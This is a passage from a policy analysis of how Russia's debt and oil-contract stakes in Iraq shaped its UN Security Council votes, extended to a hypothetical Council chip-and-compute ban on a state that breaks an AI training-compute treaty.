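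By the late 1990s, Russia's support for Iraq may even have delayed the end of the sanctions. According to The National Interest, Russia's abstentions and haggling between 1997 and 1999 encouraged Baghdad to ignore its obligations, in the belief that Moscow would defend it regardless. If so, Russia weakened the pressure on Iraq to complete the disarmament that paragraph 22 required.

In the earlier example, Lukoil's right was worth $375 million, because a contract worth $1.5 billion had an even chance that the sanctions would end in time (*p*) and an even chance that Iraq's government would then honour it (*q*). Suppose that Russia now sides with Iraq in the Council:

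- If this raises *q* to 70 per cent and leaves *p* unchanged, the right is worth $525 million.
- If Iraq also becomes more defiant, and *p* falls to 35 per cent, the right is worth $368 million, slightly less than at the start.

The probabilities are invented, but a company in Lukoil's position could lose from votes that Baghdad welcomed. Those votes made commercial sense mainly as a way to keep Iraq from cancelling contracts or giving oil to someone else, and were much less useful for bringing the contracts into force.

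### Who in Moscow cared about the money

The president directed Russia's foreign policy, and the Foreign Ministry instructed Lavrov how to vote, but many others tried to influence them. Rumer's *Prepared Testimony by Eugene Rumer Before the House International Relations Committee Hearing* (2003) describes how the Foreign Ministry lost its best staff to banks and businesses in the 1990s, and its monopoly on foreign policy to the energy ministry, the atomic energy ministry, privatised oil companies and arms exporters, among others. Rumer called the result a "free-for-all", in which a company could pursue a deal worth millions even if the deal put hundreds of millions of dollars of American aid to Russia at risk.

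The treasury had the most direct interest in the debt, but arms makers cared about it too, since it was for weapons they had built. Rumer writes that they also hoped to sell Iraq new equipment and upgrades once the sanctions ended, and that such hopes produced a powerful pro-Iraqi lobby. According to *The Break in Russian–American Relations* (Daryaee Motlagh, 2025), Primakov himself raised the debt in 1996. The article also cites the scholar Nikolai Zlobin, who thought Moscow saw the debt as a means of influencing Saddam. If he was right, the debt was partly a tool of Russian policy as well as a reason for it.

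Lukoil had good access to the government. Alekperov had been a deputy oil minister, and the company had reportedly taken its case for work under the sanctions to the Foreign Ministry in 1999. Wallander described Lukoil as one of Iraq's loudest and most influential supporters in Moscow until Baghdad cancelled its contract. According to Stepanova, Alekperov said projects in Iraq would raise Lukoil's annual output by 30 million tonnes. This is about 600,000 barrels a day, the planned output of the whole West Qurna-2 field, and most of that oil would have belonged to Iraq.

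The traders' main link to the government was the energy ministry. The party leaders who received allocations could make speeches and pass motions in parliament, but they did not instruct ambassadors. Voloshin worked beside the president, but the evidence against him is weak.

Observers disagreed about how much such groups could achieve after Putin became president in 2000. Rumer thought Putin had limited ability to settle disputes between lobbies or to put the common good ahead of their commercial interests, while The National Interest said he had complete authority over foreign policy. Rumer's strongest examples are sales to Iran, where the atomic energy ministry could negotiate and build a reactor largely by itself. But no ministry or company could cast Russia's vote in the Security Council on its own, so a lobby had to persuade the president or the Foreign Ministry.

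Diplomats knew of Russia's commercial interests, since both Ivanov and Lavrov raised them at the UN. The evidence that these interests changed a decision is much weaker. The most direct evidence is Sawers's testimony that Russians admitted to worrying about their contracts in 2001.

### Oil prices and American goodwill

Russia also exported oil, and it earned more per barrel while Iraqi oil stayed off the market. It exported $25.3 billion of oil in 2000 at about $27 a barrel, so a one-dollar fall in the price would have cost Russian exporters roughly $0.9 billion over a year. That is as much as Russia stood to gain on the reduced debt if the sanctions ended five years sooner. According to Wallander, each one-dollar change in the oil price moved Russia's output by 0.35 per cent in the same direction, and a price much below $20 would push the budget into deficit. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head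 of the oil company Yukos, feared that prices of $11 to $13 would make Russian oil companies unprofitable.

Lukoil had the same conflict of interest. It wanted Iraqi oil, but a large increase in output from other Iraqi fields would have reduced its income in Russia.

Russia's competing interest in high oil prices was strongest before December 1996, when Iraq could export very little. Ending the embargo then could have brought millions of barrels a day back to the market. By 2001 Iraq was already selling freely under the oil-for-food programme, so lifting the sanctions would have added much less oil at first. An American invasion was a greater threat to prices, because foreign companies with plenty of capital might then have expanded Iraq's fields quickly.

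Russia's conduct in the Security Council suggests that the price of oil was not its main concern. In 1994 Kozyrev proposed a timetable that could have ended the oil ban within months, and in 1999 Russia pressed the Council to abolish the ceiling on Iraq's sales. A more cynical possibility is that Russia demanded an end to the sanctions to earn Iraq's gratitude, while relying on the United States to keep the oil off the market. Russian diplomats would have behaved the same way if they had sincerely wanted the sanctions lifted, so it is impossible to tell from their votes which explanation is true.

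Russia also needed Western money. Rumer writes that Russian leaders saw good relations with the major economic powers as a condition for the aid their economy badly needed. The United States also had the largest vote in the International Monetary Fund, to which Russia turned repeatedly for loans. Russia still took Iraq's side at times. In July 1998, the month the IMF approved an emergency loan, it asked the Council to close Iraq's nuclear file. But that draft did Washington little harm, because the United States and Britain could easily stop it. Russia's need for American goodwill better explains why it so rarely did anything that would have caused Washington serious trouble.

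### Why Russia did not openly break the embargo

Iraq had wanted Lukoil and other companies to start work despite the sanctions. Russia could have declared itself no longer bound by them, but it chose to follow the UN's rules even though this somewhat hurt its economic interests, as Stepanova points out. The Jamestown Foundation reached a similar conclusion in November 1999. It expected growing pressure in Moscow to resume economic relations with Iraq, but thought the main restraint was Russia's wish to promote the UN as a counterweight to the United States and NATO.

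This is strong evidence that the Iraqi stakes did not outweigh everything else. Russia's veto gave it influence over the United States only as long as states accepted that the Council's decisions bound them. If Russia had ignored the embargo, it could hardly have complained when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq without the Council's permission.

Russia's compliance with the embargo is weaker evidence that it put principle ahead of money. Russian companies lacked the capital to develop Iraqi fields, and an open breach would have frightened off the lenders they needed and endangered their legal trade under the oil-for-food programme. A government that cared only about profit might therefore have obeyed the embargo too.

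### Whether Russia's votes changed when the stakes did

Russia's stake in the debt or the contracts changed greatly three times. If these stakes decided Russia's votes, its voting should have changed after each one.

In March 1997 Lukoil signed the West Qurna-2 contract, which gave Russia more to gain from lifting the sanctions. In May Russia's Foreign Ministry called for faster progress towards removing them. But in June Russia voted for Resolution 1115, which threatened Iraqi officials with penalties. Russia had softened the text before the vote, so it may have judged that compromising would help Iraq more than a dispute would.

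In September 1997 Russia joined the Paris Club, on terms that cut its claim on Iraq by about two-thirds. Five weeks later it took a firmer line against the United States by abstaining on Resolution 1134. The size of the debt does not explain the firmer line, though the cut existed only on paper and diplomats may still have thought of the debt as $7 billion or $8 billion.

The cancellation of Lukoil's contract in December 2002 is the most revealing of the three. Wallander told Congress two months later that the cancellation gave Lukoil a strong incentive to favour a future without Saddam. She thought Russia would probably not veto a resolution declaring Iraq in breach of its obligations. Within two weeks Ivanov announced that Russia would vote against a resolution authorising war. Russia's opposition to war had hardened even though it had lost its best commercial reason to defend Saddam's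 government.

Economic interests may still have contributed, since the debt and the oil-for-food contracts remained. Goldman suggests that the most important reason for the harder line may have been Washington's refusal to guarantee Russia's interests after the war. The cancellation is therefore strong evidence against the oilfield as the deciding factor, but weaker evidence against economic motives in general.

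### Other motives that fit the votes

#### American power and the Security Council

Russia had a strong reason to defend the Security Council whether or not Iraq owed it money. By the 1990s it was much weaker than the United States in almost every way, but it had the same veto. Wallander argued that Russia used the UN's rules and procedures to constrain American power, much as the Lilliputians tied down Gulliver. She thought Russia would have offered Iraq alliances and security guarantees if it had been trying to balance that power directly.

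Primakov gave this approach its most systematic form. As foreign minister, he sought more independence from Washington and closer relations with China and India, a policy that Daryaee Motlagh describes as the Primakov Doctrine. Russia's response to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia supports this explanation. Russia opposed the bombing as a breach of international law, even though it had no claim on Yugoslavia comparable to Iraq's debt and Lukoil's oilfield contract.

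Russia could sometimes defend the Council without opposing the United States. Rumer warned that if Putin sided with France and Germany over Iraq, the United States might act without the Council, making Russia's seat less valuable. That risk helps explain why Russia often bargained over a draft resolution and then let it pass.

#### Standing in the Middle East

Goldman writes that Moscow did not want to seem to betray an old friend. The Jamestown Foundation thought Russia hoped to regain influence in the Persian Gulf. Primakov's mediation in November 1997 served this aim by putting Russia at the centre of a crisis, though it brought no money to Lukoil or the treasury.

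Rumer doubted that Russia still had a compelling interest in the region. In his view, it saw former Soviet clients such as Iraq mainly as "bargaining chips" whose value depended on how much they mattered to other powers. Even if he was right, Russia needed to keep its influence in Baghdad to have anything to bargain with.

#### Politics at home

Nationalists in parliament attacked Kozyrev for being too friendly to the West, and Yeltsin replaced him with Primakov in 1996. Rumer writes that the special relationship with Iraq helped protect the Kremlin against Communist and nationalist charges of surrendering to the United States. According to The National Interest, Yeltsin believed that denouncing American military action made him look tough, while Putin thought that futile protests would make him look weak.

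This explains Russia's speeches better than its votes. A government that wanted to look independent without starting a serious confrontation would condemn American policy and then abstain, as Russia did in December 1999. By early 2003 the pressure was stronger. Goldman reports that more than 90 per cent of Russians and most of the political elite opposed the war.

Russia also argued that the sanctions harmed Iraqi civilians. Hunger and child mortality in the 1990s made this a serious argument, but it is hard to reconcile with Russia's refusal in 2001 to lift restrictions on most civilian trade.

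#### The reported offer on Chechnya

In November 1999, Igor Ivanov reportedly sought to keep Chechnya off the Security Council's agenda in return for Russian flexibility on Iraq. Keeping it off would have been valuable to Moscow. The Jamestown Foundation noted growing calls for the Council to discuss Russia's military campaign there, and Russia could not have vetoed adding the subject to the agenda, because that is a procedural decision that needs only nine votes.

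The Council did not take up Chechnya, and a month later Russia abstained on Resolution 1284. This sequence is consistent with a bargain, but Russia had also won several changes to the resolution, which could explain the abstention on their own. Russia denied the story, which American officials may have leaked to embarrass Moscow in Baghdad.

If the report was true, Moscow was willing to trade some of its support for Iraq for something it wanted more. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the debt and the contracts decided Russia's votes, though it would not mean they were unimportant.

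Explicit trades of this kind seem to have been rare after 2001. Notte found little evidence that Russia made its cooperation with the United States in the Middle East depend on gains elsewhere. She found that Russia more often hoped cooperation would create goodwill it could use later. Her study begins in September 2001, so it does not test the report about Chechnya.

#### Several aims at once

Russian officials could have several of these motives at once. Katz (2003), in *Playing the Angles*, lists six Russian goals before and during the war and notes that some contradicted each other. Moscow wanted to stop the United States from acting alone, but also to work with it against terrorism. It wanted to profit from Iraqi contracts that depended on the end of the sanctions, while also keeping its contracts under the oil-for-food programme.

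Some Russians complained that their government had done too little for Russia's economic interests. Before the war, the foreign-policy analyst Sergei Karaganov told RFE/RL that Russia should use the crisis, "perhaps for the first time", to establish respect for its interests, including economic ones. He did not want a repeat of Kosovo, where, in his view, Russia had rescued someone else and gained only embarrassment. His remark suggests that not everyone in Moscow thought money already guided such decisions.

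### Research on money and Council votes

The best-known statistical study of whether governments pay for influence in the Council is Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*. It concerns developing countries that hold one of the ten elected seats, each for two years. The two economists compared how much American aid a country received while on the Council with how much it received in other years, using data from 1946 to 2001. In simplified form, their model is:

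ln(aid) = *b* × seat + country effect + year effect + other factors

Here "seat" is 1 when the country is on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes changes in aid that affect all of them. The estimate of *b* was 0.466, so a seat raised American aid by 59 per cent (*e*^0.466 is about 1.59).

The timing suggests that the United States was paying for influence. Aid rose in the year of a country's election to the Council and returned to roughly its old level after the country left. The increase was nearly 170 per cent, or about $45 million for a typical member, in years when the New York Times wrote most about the Council, and there was no increase in years when it wrote least. If a seat had only drawn attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid should not have disappeared so soon after the term ended.

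Kuziemko and Werker's study does not show that the aid changed any votes. They explain that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. Governments also usually know in advance how others will vote, so they seldom propose drafts that will fail. Both problems arise in Russia's case, where some of the most important drafts never reached a vote.

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) records how each country voted on 2,530 proposed Security Council resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Elected members of the Council received more American aid and larger loans from the IMF and the World Bank only if they voted with the United States. Washington tended to reward its allies directly and to use the international lenders for less friendly countries, since open payments to them might have caused an outcry in the United States.

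Neither result applies directly to Russia. Kuziemko and Werker left out the permanent members because they never leave the Council and so have no years without a seat for comparison. Permanent members also have far more influence to sell. By one index the study cites, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the Council's voting power, and each elected member less than 0.2 per cent. An extra $45 million could matter to a poor country, but was about a thousandth of Russia's federal budget in 2000. More recent work also tends to concern elected seats. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), for example, finds that countries that give more aid are more likely to win one.

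Dreher and colleagues mention one possible reward to a permanent member for its vote. In November 1990 China abstained on the resolution authorising force against Iraq, which allowed the resolution to pass. According to the American congressman Henry Gonzalez, the US administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards. This is one politician's account, but it suggests how Washington might have competed with Baghdad for Russia's vote.

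*Oil for What?* (Heaton 2005) found that countries on the Security Council received more contracts for underpriced Iraqi oil, and more valuable ones, than countries outside it. Council members that received contracts were also more likely to vote in Iraq's favour. But Heaton found that Iraq preferred members that had already supported it, so it may have been rewarding supporters rather than changing votes. He warned that nobody may ever be able to prove that Iraq traded oil for votes.

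### Which votes the stakes explain best

A vote is good evidence that the stakes influenced Russia only if Russia would probably have acted differently without them. Suppose there is an even chance that the stakes decided a vote. If Russia had an 80 per cent chance of abstaining because of the stakes and a 70 per cent chance of abstaining without them, its abstention raises the chance that they decided the vote only to 53 per cent. If those figures were 60 and 20 per cent, its abstention would raise the chance to 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but Russia's decisions differ in a similar way.

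Russia's refusal to accept smart sanctions in 2001 is the clearest evidence that its economic stakes influenced its position. The British draft resolution would have eased civilian imports, so humanitarian concern was a reason to support it. It did not authorise force, so fear of American military action was not a strong reason to oppose it. But it threatened trade that benefited Russian firms, and Iraq had reportedly said it would cut off their contracts if Russia agreed.

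The debt and the oilfield gave Russia a further reason to refuse. If the sanctions had hurt civilians less, other governments would have had less reason to demand their end, and Russia might have had to wait longer to collect the debt and develop the oilfield. The refusal also fits Greenstock's explanation that Russia objected to prolonging the sanctions without a way out. Political and commercial motives led to the same decision, but the evidence for the commercial ones is unusually strong.

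Commercial interests also explain some of the details Russia bargained over. In 1999 it sought more parts for Iraq's oil industry, and in 2002 it accepted the goods list around the time Washington reportedly released Russian contracts. Its abstention in December 2002, when the Council added items to that list, would also have suited its exporters.

Russia's abstention on Resolution 1284 is ambiguous evidence of commercial motives. Baghdad wanted a veto, but that would have kept the ceiling on Iraqi oil sales, and Russian traders could profit from its removal. By abstaining, Russia allowed the higher sales without endorsing terms that Iraq rejected. Russia could also have abstained because it distrusted the vague conditions for suspending the sanctions.

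The debt and the contracts explain much less about Russia's votes in the 1997 disputes over inspections. Egypt and Kenya abstained with Russia on Resolution 1134, though neither had an oilfield or a comparable debt to protect. In November Russia voted for the travel ban, against Iraq's wishes, after making sure the text did not authorise force.

The debt and the contracts explain Russia's decisions on war least well. In November 2002 Russia voted for Resolution 1441, which threatened Saddam's government with "serious consequences", while Iraq was offering Russian firms $40 billion of contracts. Four months later, after Iraq had cancelled Lukoil's contract, Russia said it would vote against an invasion. Russia's wish to keep decisions about force in the Security Council explains both choices better than the money does.

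## How similar stakes in a sanctioned AI programme would affect a permanent member's vote

The UN has never imposed sanctions on an AI programme, so applying the Iraqi case to one is hypothetical. *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, an overview by the UN's political department (DPPA) that seems to date from 2025, counts 14 sanctions regimes. It describes measures against civil wars, gangs, coups, terrorism and North Korea's weapons, but none aimed at AI.

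The Security Council seems far from adopting any sanctions on AI programmes. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, found in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that divisions among members, particularly the permanent ones, had limited what the Council could agree on. Before it can impose sanctions, the Council must find a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes how AI might meet that test as "underdeveloped". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that in late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems.

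### The case

Suppose that most states, including all five permanent members, have agreed to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. One of them breaks the agreement, and the Council considers a ban on selling it advanced chips and cloud services, meaning computing power rented over the internet. A permanent member and its firms hold three stakes in the target state:

- a $10 billion loan for data centres, secured on the chips inside them;
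- unpaid invoices for chips they have already delivered;
- a contract to buy some of the data centres' future computing power.

Proposals for enforcing AI agreements contain similar penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking licences to use chips, making chips disable themselves, or restricting trade. It draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a violation can reach the Security Council.

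Cross-border AI finance already exists. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Gulf investors have also put money into American AI companies. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has bought a stake in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. That month the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Both companies are American, but a chipmaker could finance a foreign customer in the same way. Lenders have accepted chips as collateral since at least 2023, when the American cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia processors.

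The Abu Dhabi cluster comes closest to the imagined case. If the UN proposed sanctions on the Emirates, Nvidia would stand to lose a customer and OpenAI would stand to lose computing power, and their own government, the United States, could veto the sanctions. The Gulf funds' holdings fit less well, because the funds invested in American companies and neither the Emirates nor Qatar is a permanent member.

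### How each stake would pull the vote

| AI stake | Closest Iraqi stake | Effect of the ban | Likely pull on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for data centres | Soviet-era debt | The borrower earns less and may stop paying | Towards lifting the ban or exempting payments |
| Unpaid chip invoices | Soviet-era debt | The buyer may stop paying | Towards the same exemption |
| Contract for computing power | West Qurna-2 | The data centres cannot expand, and deliveries may stop | Towards lifting the ban, if the price is still good |
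| Trade that the ban permits | Oil-for-food trade | Approved suppliers face few competitors | Towards keeping the ban |

If the ban covered only chip and cloud sales, the target could still export oil, or AI services from its existing data centres, and keep paying its debt to the permanent member, so the debt would not be frozen. Like Russia's trade under the oil-for-food programme, the loan would bring in money while the sanctions were in force, and the target could threaten to stop the payments. The permanent member would have little reason to demand an end to the ban, but a strong reason to oppose extending it to banking.

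Lost chip sales might matter less to a permanent member than lost car and harvester sales did to Russia, because as long as chips are scarce, a chipmaker can sell the same chips to another customer. Data-centre owners in the permanent member's country would even gain from having one less competitor, as Russian oil exporters did.

The timing of the stakes also differs from the Iraq case. Lukoil signed its contract when the embargo was already in place, whereas in the AI case the permanent member holds all three stakes before the Council votes and can prevent the ban with its veto alone.

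The permanent member might not need to use its veto. An exemption for payments on old contracts would protect most of the loan, and the member could then vote for the ban without appearing to shield a violator. The stakes would therefore probably affect the wording of the resolution before they affected the vote, much as Russia often bargained over a text and then let it pass. If bargaining failed, the member could respectably justify a veto under Article 39 by arguing that a large training run is no threat to peace.

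### Chips lose value while the sanctions last

The oil at West Qurna-2 was still in the ground when Lukoil won the field again in 2009. Chips age quickly, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. If the chips behind the $10 billion loan are worth $10 billion at first and lose 30 per cent of their value each year, they are worth 10 × 0.7^*t* billion dollars after *t* years:

| Years of sanctions | Value of the chips | Loss from waiting another year |
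|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 1 | $7.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2 | $4.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3 | $3.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 5 | $1.7 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the borrower has stopped paying and the lender can recover only the chips, pressure to lift the sanctions should peak in the first year or two. After three years the lender has lost $6.6 billion, and another year costs it only a third as much as the first. It may well write off the loan at that point. If the sanctions lasted as long as those on Iraq, almost 13 years, the chips would be worth less than $100 million.

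A government guarantee would change this. Suppose the target's treasury has promised to repay the full $10 billion whatever happens to the data centres. At the 10 per cent discount rate used for Iraq, repayment three years late and without interest is still worth $7.5 billion, so the lender has good reason to keep pressing. A written-off claim can also remain a bargaining chip, as Iraq's debt did for Russia.

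Unlike Russia, a lender with a claim on the chips could also ask to repossess them and ship them out of the country, which would serve the purpose of the sanctions. The Council could explicitly allow this. The target would probably refuse to hand over the chips, but the lender's dispute would then be with the target rather than over the sanctions.

The contract for computing power could lose its value even faster than the loan. Suppose a firm pays $1 billion a year under the contract for computing power that would cost $1.3 billion elsewhere. If the market price falls by 30 per cent in the first year, the alternative costs $910 million and the firm is overpaying by $90 million. It might then welcome sanctions that excused it from the contract. Lukoil's production-sharing agreement carried no such risk because it did not fix a price.

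Falling chip prices do not make the programme safer, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. After three years at that rate, the same data centres could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the sanctions began. The estimate is an average of past progress, and a sanctioned state might not keep up with it. If it did, supporters of the sanctions would have more reason to keep them, even as the lender had less and less reason to fight them.

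Chipmakers might become the main opponents of the sanctions as lenders lost interest. The longer the ban lasted, the more new chips the target would need to catch up, and the larger the orders it could promise for when the sanctions ended. Iraq's run-down oil industry let Baghdad make the same kind of promise.

### Security interests

The permanent member might worry more about losing access to an AI model that the target runs than about losing money, if its army, intelligence agencies or companies depended on that model. The target could cut off a foreign user within minutes and restore access the next day, whereas Iraq could cancel an oilfield contract only once. This makes the target's threat easier to use and more believable. The target would keep this leverage only until the permanent member found another model that was good enough.

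The permanent member might also fear the programme it had helped to pay for. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ban would cost the lender $6.6 billion and that the programme could cause a disaster costing the lender's country $10 trillion. A vote for the ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.066 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500. A government that took such a risk seriously would not let the loan decide its vote. The loan matters much more if the government thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that the target will get its chips anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

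Russia's recent dealings with Iran and North Korea are a real example of a security stake. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Britain accuses Russia of using Iranian-designed drones and North Korean missiles in Ukraine and of helping both countries evade UN sanctions. Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel monitoring the North Korean sanctions in March 2024, and in September 2026 it joined China in vetoing the renewal of the Iranian one. An American diplomat said the experts would have "shined the light" on forbidden defence cooperation. Russia gave a legal reason for the Iranian veto, arguing that the sanctions had already expired, so its motive is open to dispute. The vetoes did not end the sanctions, but they made violations harder to expose.

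### When the target is a permanent member or its partner

The companies that train the most capable AI models are mostly American or Chinese. If the United States or China broke the agreement, it would veto any sanctions on itself, so there would be none for a reverse veto to keep in place. A close partner of either could expect similar protection.

The Iraqi case therefore applies only to states that can train a model above the limit, probably with foreign money and chips, but that no permanent member values enough to block the sanctions. Few states meet both conditions, because a government whose firms have invested heavily in a country is more likely to treat it as a partner.

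Most proposals for controlling chips would not need the Council's consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that a new international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. It notes that the United States and its allies already coordinate export controls on advanced chips and on the few products needed to make them, such as lithography machines.

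Because so few countries control the chip supply, a Council vote would matter less than it did for oil. A permanent member without a leading chip industry could veto a UN ban, and the target country might still be unable to buy chips. A permanent member that dominates the supply could stop sales by refusing export licences, so chipmakers and lenders would lobby the officials who issue them. National sanctions, which also need no Council vote, disrupted Lukoil's work at West Qurna-2 in 2025.

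A Council resolution would still help, because it would bind states outside the coalition that might resell chips to the target. National controls can also fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that shared export controls appear hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

### Why the abstention rule would not apply

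Article 27(3) of the UN Charter addresses conflicts of interest in the Security Council by requiring that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", even if it is a permanent member. But the rule covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph on regional organisations. Sanctions come under Chapter VII, where obligatory abstentions do not affect the veto, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014).

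Even if the rule did cover sanctions, a lender might escape it. The rule applies only to a party to a dispute, and the Council would be dealing with the target's breach of an AI agreement, which may not count as a dispute involving the lender. Members have argued over whether a state that gives another substantial support counts as a party, but they have avoided settling such questions. Argentina was the last state to abstain under the rule, in June 1960, over Israel's capture of Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, re-examines the rule in light of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but also places it under Chapter VI. Extending it to sanctions would probably take a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

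### Rules about claims and contracts

The simplest reform would be disclosure. Each Council member could publish what the target country owes its government, state banks and large companies, and what contracts they hold there. This would help other members judge that member's arguments, but it might not change its vote. The Iraqi debt and the Lukoil contract were already public, so disclosure by Russia would have revealed mainly the oil allocations. For an AI programme, disclosure would have to cover loans that a fund or chipmaker held through a subsidiary in a third country.

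The Council could also forbid contracts that take effect when the sanctions end. Such a rule would have stopped Iraq from signing the West Qurna-2 contract with Lukoil during the embargo. It could not erase older debts or prevent informal promises, like the unsigned $40 billion package that Baghdad announced in 2002. A member hoping for such contracts could also insist that the rule be removed before it let the resolution pass.

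For older claims, the Council could fix the treatment of creditors when it imposes the sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed that year's nuclear deal with Iran, contains several rules of this kind in case the sanctions came back:

- The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before their return, provided the work was consistent with the deal, the resolution and the earlier sanctions resolutions.
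- A person or company on the sanctions list could still make payments due under a contract signed before its listing, if certain conditions were met.
- States should make sure that Iran could not claim compensation for contracts that the sanctions had prevented others from performing.

The condition about earlier resolutions could remove much of the protection for old contracts, because those resolutions contain the bans that would return. The payment rule would be more useful to an AI programme's lenders. If the target could legally pay old loans and invoices, its lenders would not need the sanctions lifted, though the target could still threaten to default. The Council could remove that threat by having buyers of the target's exports pay part of the price into an account for creditors. However, lenders that expected the Council to protect them would have less reason to avoid a risky AI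 programme.

The rule on compensation could have protected Lukoil from an Iraqi lawsuit over the work it had not done, but it would not have stopped Baghdad from cancelling the contract.

An expiry date would make sanctions easier to adopt, but it would give the permanent member's stakes more influence. A single veto could then block renewal, so the target would have a strong incentive to offer a permanent member new contracts in return for a veto. In a recent example of sanctions ending through non-renewal, those on Mali lapsed in August 2023 after the Council failed to agree on extending them, according to UN DPPA.

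### Snapback

Resolution 2231 dealt with the veto more directly, through a procedure known as "snapback". The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of the nuclear deal, but arranged for them to return without a vote in favour. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. A participant in the deal that believes Iran is seriously breaking it takes the matter to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
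2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day period begins.
3. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
4. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

The procedure turns the reverse veto into a way of restoring sanctions, because a permanent member that wants them back can veto the resolution continuing the relief. A member that wants to protect Iran has nothing to veto and must find nine votes to continue the relief, with no other permanent member opposed.

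France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for the draft to continue the relief. Nine members voted against it and two abstained, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions by six months also failed, as Reuters' *UN reinstates arms embargo, other sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

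In an AI agreement, the Council would have no sanctions to restore. It would have to write the chip ban in advance and keep it inactive until a state broke the limits. The permanent members could accept this most easily before they knew which state that would be and before their firms had lent it billions. Lenders would then know that a ban could take effect over their government's objection. They would probably charge more or lend less, so the stakes would be smaller when a state broke the limits.

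The agreement would also have to specify who could start the procedure. Under Resolution 2231, any participant that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could do so, and the Council dismissed an American attempt in 2020 because the United States had left the deal. In 2025 Russia argued that the three European states had skipped the required dispute process. An AI agreement could require a finding by inspectors instead, which would make politically motivated use of the procedure less likely, but a state might then block the sanctions by keeping inspectors out. A state also could not simply cite Resolution 2231 as a precedent, because the Council wrote into it that the Iran deal set none.

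Since the sanctions on Iran returned, Russia and China have resisted their enforcement. They maintain that the measures ended for good in October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. The committee overseeing the sanctions had not met once in the year since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the Council must agree on the members of the expert panel by consensus. It never appointed any. China and Russia rejected eight candidates in April, according to diplomats cited by The National. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members had voted for it. The sanctions themselves remain in effect, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal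 for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

A permanent member with money in a sanctioned AI programme could use the same methods. It could not stop the ban from taking effect, but it could block the committee that interprets the ban and the experts who might catch its firms selling chips through a third country. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by assigning monitoring to a permanent inspectorate outside the Council, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material. The agency has continued to report on Iran without the Council's expert panel, but it has had no access to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.
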